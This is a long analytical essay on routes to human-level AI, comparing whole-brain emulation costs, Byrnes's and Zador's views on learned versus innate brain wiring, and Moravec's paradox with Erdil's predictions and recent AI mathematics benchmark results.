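A few large commercial data centres could store the compressed images of a whole human brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the brain comes to about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes each, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or about a seventh of one estimate of all the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing, which reduces the total to about 19 exabytes. A large commercial data centre can hold up to several exabytes.

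### The price of a neuron

Tracing is difficult because a single mistake can break an axon in two or join it to a neighbour, and an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. People have to find and correct these mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders have finished only 104 of some 16,000 neurons in the largest piece of human cortex imaged at this resolution, which is about a cubic millimetre.

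The cost of a reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more elaborate. Proofreading just the local branches of one large cortical neuron takes around 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. If every neuron cost that much, proofreading a whole brain would cost $28 billion for a mouse and $34 trillion for a human.

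Published totals for the mouse are lower but vary widely. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a proofreading cost of more than $1 billion, while Schons takes $7–21 billion from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. For 70 million neurons, those totals work out to about $14 and $100–300 per neuron. Neither reflects much of the savings from the latest software. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, has reportedly increased proofreaders' output 84-fold on high-quality images. If it did as well on every kind of neuron, the cost per neuron would fall from $400 to about $5, and a human brain would still cost around $400 billion.

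A different approach is to label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can recognise two fragments of the same cell even when a slice between them is missing. The research organisation E11 Bio is developing these labels. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a combination, but this matters mainly when the cells are connected, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate would be the case for about 10 million neurons. Getting the proteins into the cells is harder. Viruses deliver the genes for them, and one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the cells in the brain. The cells must also be alive, so a human volunteer would have to receive the treatment before death.

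Schons calculates that for a whole connectome to cost about a billion dollars, the price per neuron must fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. He expects software to largely solve proofreading soon. Extrapolating from projected mouse costs, he estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. The first would cost a little over a dollar per neuron, a hundredth of today's price for a small fish. The price per neuron has already fallen by a larger factor since the first worm connectome.

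### The rules by which neurons respond and change

A map of a brain's wiring is static. To simulate the brain's activity, modellers also need rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how they change with use. Researchers understand the faster of these processes better than the slower ones.

How neurons respond within a few milliseconds is fairly well known. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations of 1952 reproduce the shape and timing of real spikes, and researchers can now fit such equations to recordings automatically. Over periods of up to a few seconds, synapses weaken or strengthen with repeated use. The Tsodyks-Markram model treats a synapse as having a stock of resources that each spike partly uses up and that then recovers. This simple model fits experimental data well.

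Most models of learning build on the idea that synapses strengthen when the neurons on either side are active together. In one version, a synapse strengthens if its incoming spike arrives tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule fails to capture the effects of firing rate and rapid bursts, so modellers have added terms for groups of spikes or for calcium entering the cell. Over hours and days, memory also depends on chains of chemical reactions that are hard to follow in living tissue, and over days and weeks neurons gain and lose connections. Scans fine enough to show every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot scan the same brain before and after it learns something.

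Most large simulations avoid the problem by freezing the synapses, except perhaps for changes that fade within seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues do this in both human emulations whose hardware needs they estimate, and acknowledge that neither could form new memories. A frozen copy of an experienced plumber might still free a corroded nut, but it could not learn to use a tool released after the scan. It would not match people at computer-based work for long either. The unknown rules of plasticity are therefore a bigger obstacle to human-level AI by this route than the size of the scan, which could be overcome just by buying more microscopes.

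### The computer for a human emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues consider a simple and a more detailed emulation. The table scales their figures for a single mouse neuron up to the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, on the rough assumption that a human neuron needs the same.

| | Simple | More detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron model | One point | Five compartments, each with ion channels |
| Synapse model | Fixed strength | Strength varies for seconds after use |
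| FLOP/s for neurons | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

The table leaves out the work of updating synapses, which is usually the larger cost. Conventional simulations update every synapse, even the silent ones, once every tenth of a millisecond. If each update takes ten operations, then 10^14 synapses need:

10^14 synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 10 FLOP = 10^19 FLOP/s

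Schons gives the same total for a human brain, about 10^19 FLOP/s, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That total is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, mostly because it includes updating silent synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At one spike a second and 100 FLOP per update, all the synapses together would need only 10^16 FLOP/s. The total would then be about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the simple emulation and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the more detailed one, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. Few existing simulation programs for ordinary graphics chips update synapses only when spikes arrive.

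Memory then determines how many chips the emulation needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16,000 to 33,000 of them could hold the emulation, in line with Schons's figure of about 20,000 graphics chips. The company xAI has already built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has enough memory but may not be fast enough for the conventional method. An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only when multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is the main work in a language model. On the scattered arithmetic of a brain simulation, its peak is closer to 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so reaching 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 150,000 chips even with no delays in supplying them with data.

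In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed, mainly because the chips spent so long exchanging messages. The team guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan of one of its members and allowed only 600 synapses per neuron, several times fewer than in a real brain. Because of these simplifications, the experiment provides useful evidence about computers but little about brains. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of experimental data, and that hardware and algorithms matter less.

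### A body, senses and surroundings

A copied brain has the ability to see and grasp but no eyes or hands. Its builders must convert light, sound and touch into spikes in the right nerve fibres, much as a cochlear implant does with sound. They must also convert the brain's outgoing spikes into movement. A simulated body in a simulated room might be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues point to programs from robotics and medicine, such as MuJoCo and OpenSim, which already model contact, muscles and joints.

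Emulation could supply the skill of controlling a hand, but engineers would still have to build the hand. An emulated programmer could work from a simulated desk, but an emulated plumber would need a robot body with hands as strong and sensitive as a person's. The plumber's emulation would also have to run in real time. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, a one-second movement would take two minutes.

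Opinions differ on how closely the new body must resemble the old one. People tune their movements to the length and weight of their own limbs, and some of this tuning takes place in the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect mood and drive. But people survive the loss of limbs, eyes or hearing with their memories and personality intact, so a generic body may be good enough as long as the brain can adapt to it. Adapting requires plasticity, and an emulation without it could remain permanently clumsy in an unfamiliar body, so the problems of plasticity and embodiment would have to be solved together.

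Zanichelli and colleagues note that people deprived of sensation or movement can lose normal brain function, so an emulation probably cannot run for long without an environment to sense and move in, even if it is only meant to think.

### Leaving out the regions for movement

If the aim is a machine that only reasons, copying the whole brain seems wasteful. The cerebral cortex has only a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Leaving out the cerebellum would remove most of the neurons but a smaller share of the scanning, because its cells are small and tightly packed. Zanichelli and colleagues raise the possibility of emulating only certain regions but don't say whether it would work.

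Cutting regions out of a copied brain, however, requires the knowledge that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. The builders would have to know that a region contributes nothing important to reasoning, and what signals the remaining regions normally receive from it. Removing a region that helps with both movement and planning would damage the planning too, and the builders might not be able to tell that fault from a mistake in the scan. They would also lose the clearest test of the model, which is to compare its behaviour with that of the living animal or person.

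Copying the whole brain first and removing parts later would be safer. In software, researchers could switch off one region at a time, observe what the emulation can no longer do and then restore the region, an experiment that no living person could undergo. Removing unneeded regions would reduce the computing needed to run later copies, but not the work of scanning the first brain. A first emulation would therefore include vision and dexterity, even if no one wanted them.

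Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, combining data from many people instead of preserving one person's memories and character. Such a model would not meet the strict definition of a whole-brain emulation, but it could still be human-level AI if it could learn.

### How much chemistry is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom report what participants in a 2007 Oxford workshop thought about the level of detail that emulation requires. Most chose levels 4 to 6, which run from spikes down to the concentrations of small molecules. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might have to represent the states and positions of proteins, but that later ones could use level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought that level 4 might capture what is particular to one brain, but that ion channels,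 chemical messengers and random variation at synapses would probably make level 6 or beyond necessary.

A show of hands among specialists in 2007 settles very little. Carlsmith found that slow chemical signals add little to the brain's computation, which gives some reason to think that coarse models will be enough. But a process that takes little computation can still be hard to measure, because each additional protein needs its own label and its own set of images. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain in a year would produce 600 terabits of data a second in greyscale and 18 petabits with thirty colours, before compression. Small chemical differences also affect behaviour. For example, sedatives such as benzodiazepines can leave a person able to hold a conversation but much less able to remember it. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might likewise pass a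 short test and then fail to learn normally.

Computing power puts a practical limit on how detailed an emulation can be. Simulations of individual atoms typically cover no more than a few millionths of a second, even on powerful computers, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful. They think only experiments can decide how much detail is needed between that extreme and a model of spikes alone. They propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same worms, flies and young fish, building models at different levels of detail, and testing which details improve the predictions.

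That is a sensible plan, but results from a fish may not hold for a person, and Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron could need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Researchers also have to choose the labels before the scan, because scanning destroys the brain. If they later found they had left out an important protein, they might have to start over with another person's brain.

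## The view that the brain's ways of learning are enough

A project that borrows only the brain's ways of learning needs the rules by which a brain changes with experience, but it doesn't need to scan a brain, trace axons or choose which proteins to label. Emulation researchers lack those rules too, so most of them keep the synapses fixed in their models. Supporters of the learning approach hope that a machine with the right rules would acquire everything else for itself, as a child does.

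A learned system is usually far more complicated than its learning method. A trained neural network can contain billions of numbers that nobody chose and that researchers struggle to interpret, while the procedure that set them takes a few pages to describe. If brains are similar, learning produces much of the complexity that neuroscientists find in an adult brain, and engineers would not have to design it.

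Byrnes, the physicist turned AI safety researcher who criticized Dettmers's formula, has developed this view in a long series of posts, which he last revised in January 2026.

### The parts that learn and the parts that are built in

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they start out useful. A region "learns from scratch" if its first outputs help the animal no more than random outputs would, and improve only with experience. He compares such regions to a memory, which starts empty but is valuable to an adult.

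| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, striatum (a deep region involved in choosing actions) and cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Share of brain volume | Over 90 per cent | Under 10 per cent |
| At birth | Useless | Active and useful |
| Work | Modelling the world, planning, learned skills | Instincts, reflexes, and signals that train the rest |
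| Vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |

Byrnes argues that the cortex learns its content from scratch but is not a blank slate, because the genome supplies rules for learning and for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. The built-in regions can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number without learning a skill.

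The Steering Subsystem is named for its influence on learning. *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) gives the example of a squirrel and a person, whose cortexes run broadly similar learning methods but learn very different things. Byrnes attributes this to their brainstems rewarding different behaviour, such as burying nuts for the squirrel and gaining social status for the person. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports this division and adds a 2016 proposal that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

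The division also explains why mammals process vision twice. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects the shape and makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a swooping bird. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude visual system, with fixed detectors that genes can connect to fixed responses.

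### How good is the evidence?

If the cortex starts out useless, other regions must produce everything a newborn does. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But newborns are hard to study. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. Studying older babies is no easier, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

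Another argument starts from the fairly uniform appearance of the cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single cortical learning method to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found much the same architecture throughout the cortex, even though different areas handle vision, language and movement. Learning would explain how similar tissue comes to do such different work, just as engineers can train one type of artificial network to produce text, music or robot commands. Byrnes acknowledges that the areas differ in their layers and long-range connections, which he regards as different settings of one method. The argument is suggestive, but similar-looking tissue could still contain different innate circuits, much as two identical memory chips can hold different programs.

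The cerebellum provides more specific evidence. It has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations, and Byrnes thinks these cells connect to nearby inputs at random. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a comparable structure. A neuron that receives randomly mixed signals can't use them until it has learned what they mean. Recent atlases of brain cells also fit his account. They show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he expects many special-purpose circuits, and less in the much larger cortex and cerebellum.

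Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept explaining other facts about the brain. That should persuade others less than it persuades him, because he chose which facts to explain and judged the explanations himself. He also reports that few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would probably reject his answer, since they see the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms that evolution shaped for particular problems.

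### Why the method might be simple

People invented quantum mechanics with brains that evolved long before anyone needed it. Byrnes infers from this that the cortex must rely on very general regularities, for example that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. An intricate method built around life on the savannah would be little help with physics.

He accepts that the details may be complicated. One study distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex, each with its own place in the wiring plan. But engineers could copy such details from published neuroscience. Some may also be unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job.

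The built-in part of a machine could be simpler still. Byrnes suspects that the machine needs some form of curiosity and a tendency to attend to people and language, perhaps only early in training. He sees no sign that intelligence depends on hunger, fear of spiders or the usual social instincts. This worries him because developers could then build a highly capable machine without the instincts that lead most people to care about one another.

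In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do, he says, and he takes the disagreement as evidence that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. He expects that once somebody finds them, a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level machine, physical tasks included, with a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to a machine that outperforms people in nearly every field would take no more than 30 person-years of research.

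A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of research to develop. Byrnes expects most of the work on a brain-inspired system to come before it can do anything useful, with little left afterwards. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models needed a long series of improvements because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing, and that a brain-inspired system would not.

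The commenter has the stronger argument. Even if Byrnes is right that the core is simple, the brain might combine twenty good ideas, each hard to discover and each adding only a modest improvement. Progress would then be gradual, and the first impressive machine would still need much improvement. Byrnes is far less certain about the timing than about the method. He expects superintelligent AI of this kind in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

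### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome sets a limit on how much of the brain's wiring can be innate. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes

Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A complete list of the brain's connections would have to name the target of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so for 10^14 synapses the list comes to:

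10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and the list would still leave out the strength of each synapse. Even one bit per synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and people share a significant part of it with plants. The machinery of the cell or the womb does not get around the limit, because the genome also contains the design for that machinery.

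Erdil concludes that the genome can encode only the brain's general architecture, its training method and some basic instincts. He therefore compares evolution to the work of engineers who decide how to build and train a neural network. He thinks the training itself happens within each lifetime, so he rejects the common comparison between evolution and training. For biological anchors, this suggests that the relevant amount of training is about 10^24 FLOP, the total for thirty years of life, rather than the vastly larger total for all of evolution.

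The calculation rules out a genome that stores a list of arbitrary connections, but it allows innate wiring that follows a rule. A short instruction such as "connect every cell of type A to the nearest cells of type B" can determine millions of synapses. Small animals may not need such rules. The roundworm has about 7,000 synapses among its 302 neurons, so a full list would take around 8 kilobytes, and its genome can hold 25 megabytes.

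### Zador's case for inherited wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts the same arithmetic but draws a different conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he pointed out that a foal can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt, which leaves too little time for them to have learned these skills. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from innate circuits, and that evolution had to compress those circuits into general wiring rules because the genome is small. Compression may even have helped, because a rule too short to encode the details of one situation has to capture what many situations have in common.

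On this view, AI researchers who compare their training methods with a child's learning are mistaken, because a child starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have prepared to learn certain things quickly. A network that starts with random connections needs huge numbers of examples to make up for lacking that preparation.

Byrnes objects that Zador never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. A foal's first steps could come entirely from its brainstem and spinal cord, in which case they would not be evidence of how the cortex develops. This is a fair reply to the examples of newborn animals, but a weaker one to the claim about learning speed, because the innate wiring plan and settings that Byrnes grants the cortex could themselves contain a lot of compressed knowledge. Both agree that something innate guides learning, but they disagree about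 whether it includes working circuits in the cortex, and no experiment has settled that yet.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador, Shuvaev, Lachi and Koulakov later tested whether a working network could pass through such a narrow bottleneck. They used a small network as an artificial genome. Given a short label for each of two neurons in a much larger network, it output the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generated the large network, which the researchers then tested before it had received any training of its own.

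The researchers compressed several standard types of network by several orders of magnitude, and the untrained networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. Compression also helped the networks learn new tasks and adapt to new data, on complex tasks but not simple ones. This is good evidence that short wiring rules can encode skills. It doesn't establish that evolution found such rules for the human cortex, because the skills in the experiment came from ordinary training, the results of which the researchers then compressed. A real genome also has to achieve far more compression, by a factor of hundreds of thousands to account for every synapse.

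### Does the brain get harder to understand?

Engineers cannot use even a simple learning method until somebody discovers it. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain-mapping research institute, doubted that this would happen soon. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each further step takes more work. Allen thought the brain was an especially clear case because evolution had refined each of its structures for a particular job.

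Kurzweil replied the same year, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, with a version of the genome argument. He estimated that the genome, with repetition removed, contains about 50 million bytes of design information, roughly half of it for the brain. That is far too little to specify each structure separately. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and that researchers need to understand only those patterns.

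Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes limits how long a description of the newborn brain needs to be, but it is little help in estimating how long people will take to find that description. That much space would hold roughly five million words of English, and well-compressed information is hard to interpret because it looks like noise.

Allen's brake applies most clearly to the adult brain, which includes everything a lifetime has added. Someone looking only for the learning method can ignore most of those additions and many innate details, such as which muscles contract when a person vomits. Still, Allen would have predicted the dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex's layers. The cortex is the most repetitive part of the brain, but more data has not yet produced agreement even there.

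### What neuroscience has given AI

The clearest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience is the convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across a whole image and combines their results in layers. Antikythera's *7 Ourselves* describes the network's design as directly inspired by the visual cortex. Reinforcement learning drew more on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward than on neuroscience, and neuroscientists only later recognised its error signal in dopamine neurons.

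Backpropagation, the main training method of modern AI, has no such origin. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the network's layers. Byrnes notes that neurons can't do standard backpropagation, and that researchers have proposed many substitutes without agreeing on which, if any, the brain uses.

Later developments have moved further from the brain. Arslan (2025), in *Artificial Human Intelligence*, observes that developers now rely more on larger models and more data, and less on built-in structure. He cites a 2022 comparison in which image-recognition networks became more accurate while the features they relied on became less like the ones people use. Engineers designed residual networks, a widely used type, for efficiency, and researchers later noticed parallels with the brain. Arslan also argues that models from the Chinese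 developer DeepSeek draw indirectly on biological principles such as specialised modules. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because engineers and evolution can reach the same solution separately.

One of Arslan's examples is more convincing. Newborns see poorly, and their vision sharpens over several months. When researchers trained a network first on blurred images and then on sharp ones, it performed better across various levels of blur than networks trained in other ways. So it may be worth copying the brain's developmental timetable as well as its wiring.

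In an interview with The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano said he expects AI to keep succeeding even as it diverges from neuroscience. The record so far supports him, but developers could still borrow ideas from the brain, most likely to help AI learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares updating a language model to relearning driving from the first lesson to add parallel parking, because developers have to retrain the model on the old material along with the new.

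Researchers were still working on this problem in mid-2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues report in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field largely treats it as a problem of managing context, the text a model has in front of it. That approach leaves the model's connections unchanged. Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating text, and that any lasting learning would have to come from a separate program that gathers data and continues the training. He leaves open whether such a program could work. If it did, developers would have solved the problem without using the brain's method.

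### Learned hands or inherited hands

Byrnes thinks a machine with the cortex's learning method would learn to see and handle things the same way it learned everything else. He points out that a person controlling an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, although evolution never prepared anyone for that robot. A sufficiently capable AI would likewise need no separate research programme in robotics. It might then learn plumbing soon after programming, once it had a suitable body and enough practice.

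Byrnes also doesn't think that reasoning has to wait for those skills. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body turned out to matter, Byrnes would give the machine a virtual or robot body.

Zador's view implies more work for engineers. If vision and dexterity depend on wiring that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, a general learning method would acquire them slowly or badly, and engineers would have to discover that wiring separately. Zador and others later proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare machines with animals at such skills.

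Human dexterity fits Byrnes's account better than a foal's walking does. Children take months to reach for things reliably and years to tie a shoelace, which leaves plenty of time for learning. But the nervous system also matures during that time, so slow development doesn't prove that these skills are learned. Vision offers some support to both sides. The convolutional network's repeated detectors follow a compact wiring rule of the kind Zador has in mind, and its designers had to supply that rule. Later networks with less built-in structure, however, learned to see well when trained on enough images.

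Manufacturers can also train one robot for as long as necessary and copy all its connections into the next, whereas an animal such as a foal inherits only what fits in its genome. Very long training could therefore replace inherited wiring, provided engineers could collect enough experience of touching and handling things.

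## The view that reasoning can be automated before seeing and handling

Developers who cannot collect that much experience of touch might still build a machine that reasons. By 1965, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems, but no robot could reliably pick up a block. Many people in AI expect machines to keep advancing in that order and to take over programming before plumbing. The usual argument for this comes from Moravec.

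### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found this out in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. About twenty years later, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

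Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

His explanation was that survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. He called abstract thought "a new trick" that brains are still bad at. People misjudge how hard tasks are because they compare themselves with one another. Crossing a crowded room seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while long division seems hard because human brains do it poorly.

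Moravec, like the roboticist Rodney Brooks, expected faster progress from robots that first learned to see and move than from work concentrated on reasoning. He thought the reasoning programs of his day had dealt with about a millionth of the problem. He predicted robots as clever as monkeys in the 2020s and robots that reason like people in the 2030s.

### Erdil's version

Erdil expects an ability that evolved long ago to be hard to reproduce only if it has also been under strong selection.

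Erdil argues that a brain might do a task better than a machine because it has more computation, more data or better algorithms. By his estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain in computation and learned from much more data. Where people still did better, the brain must have had better algorithms, helped by organs such as the eye. Natural selection finds good algorithms slowly. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory population. The brain's best algorithms should therefore be for abilities that have mattered for a very long time. Erdil concedes that this assumes evolution still had something to improve. If it reached the best possible design early, the extra time made no difference.

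Small differences between people in an ability are a sign that it has been under strong selection, because those who were bad at it left few descendants. For example, Erdil does not expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make someone ten times as productive at mathematical research.

Walking and chess show the same contrast. The fastest runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary healthy adult could walk it in about nine, so the best are about 4.5 times as fast. But the world chess champion would still win practically every game against an ordinary adult who had 4.5 times as long to think. Our ancestors had to travel on foot to survive, whereas chess is roughly 1,500 years old and hardly anyone's survival has depended on it. Machines beat the world champion at chess long before they could walk well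 over rough ground.

As Erdil notes, the comparison is fair only between people with similar amounts of practice, and most adults have walked every day since infancy but never studied chess. The violin is one exception to the pattern. Violinists differ enormously after the same number of lessons, which by this reasoning should make the violin easy to automate, but playing it takes very fine finger control. Variation between people is therefore a weak guide on its own, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

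### How his predictions have done

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate these kinds of work relatively early, at least in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- much of senior management, especially what managers can do remotely

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The work he expected to be automated earlier lacks a long evolutionary history, and he thought developers could make up for scarce data by paying people to produce more or by generating it artificially.

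Progress has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished research-level problems from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil worked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in one run, or 13 per cent. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98 per cent. Days later, the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had put the chance of any score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year at only 4 per cent.

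The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems in June 2026 and reduced the set to 43. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But that access cannot explain much of the result, since a model that solves nearly all the problems must have solved most of the ones OpenAI had not seen.

Problems that no person has solved are a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each and no human help. Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, and the other models solved none. Solving two would be an achievement for most mathematicians, but the result is a useful check on announcements that mention only successes. In August 2026, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten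 open problems. According to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, the computing would have cost around $2,000, and people helped to prepare the manuscripts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, though nobody outside the company knows how many.

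OpenAI calls Astra the state of the art for software, but that compares it with other models, not with engineers. Erdil's prediction about the later group has held up so far. No robot does a plumber's job, although Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that one company's robot completed 11 of 15 household challenges within months. The roboticist who set the challenges had expected them to take years.

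These are good predictions, but they are weak evidence for the explanation behind them. At the end of 2024, AI systems were already much better at mathematics than at handling objects, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted the same order without considering evolution.

### Birds and aircraft

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo disputes the common argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain is so complicated, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution tends to produce such designs even when a simple and wasteful one would work almost as well for human purposes. A bird's wing bends and twists through every beat, but inventors built aircraft without copying it. They needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and once they had one, they soon worked out how to control a machine in the air.

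Kokotajlo thinks size and amount of training may matter for AI in the way engine power mattered for flight. A sceptic who points to some intricate feature of the brain therefore has to argue both that a machine needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power, but few sceptics argue both points.

Flight is only one precedent, and others are less encouraging. The Sun produces energy by fusion without intricate machinery, yet engineers have spent decades trying to build a fusion power station. No one has built a machine that copies itself from simple chemicals as a bacterium does, and there is no obvious equivalent of the bigger engine that helped with flight. Kokotajlo's argument rebuts a bad reason for thinking AI is difficult, but it is only weak evidence that AI is easy.

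If a refined natural design is little evidence that a function is hard to engineer, Moravec's explanation is also weaker, because hundreds of millions of years of selection on eyes and limbs are then little evidence that robots will struggle. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without anything like a hand. But people designed the dishwasher's surroundings to suit it, while a plumber in an unfamiliar house has to deal with whatever is there. The plumber's task is more like landing on a twig in a gusty wind, which birds do easily and aircraft still cannot do. Erdil can also reply that his case rests partly on how poorly AI systems have performed at these tasks.

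### Narayanan's criticism

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the observation and the explanation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has ever tested the popular form of the paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other.

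The result would depend on which tasks went into the sample. Narayanan sorts them into four boxes:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

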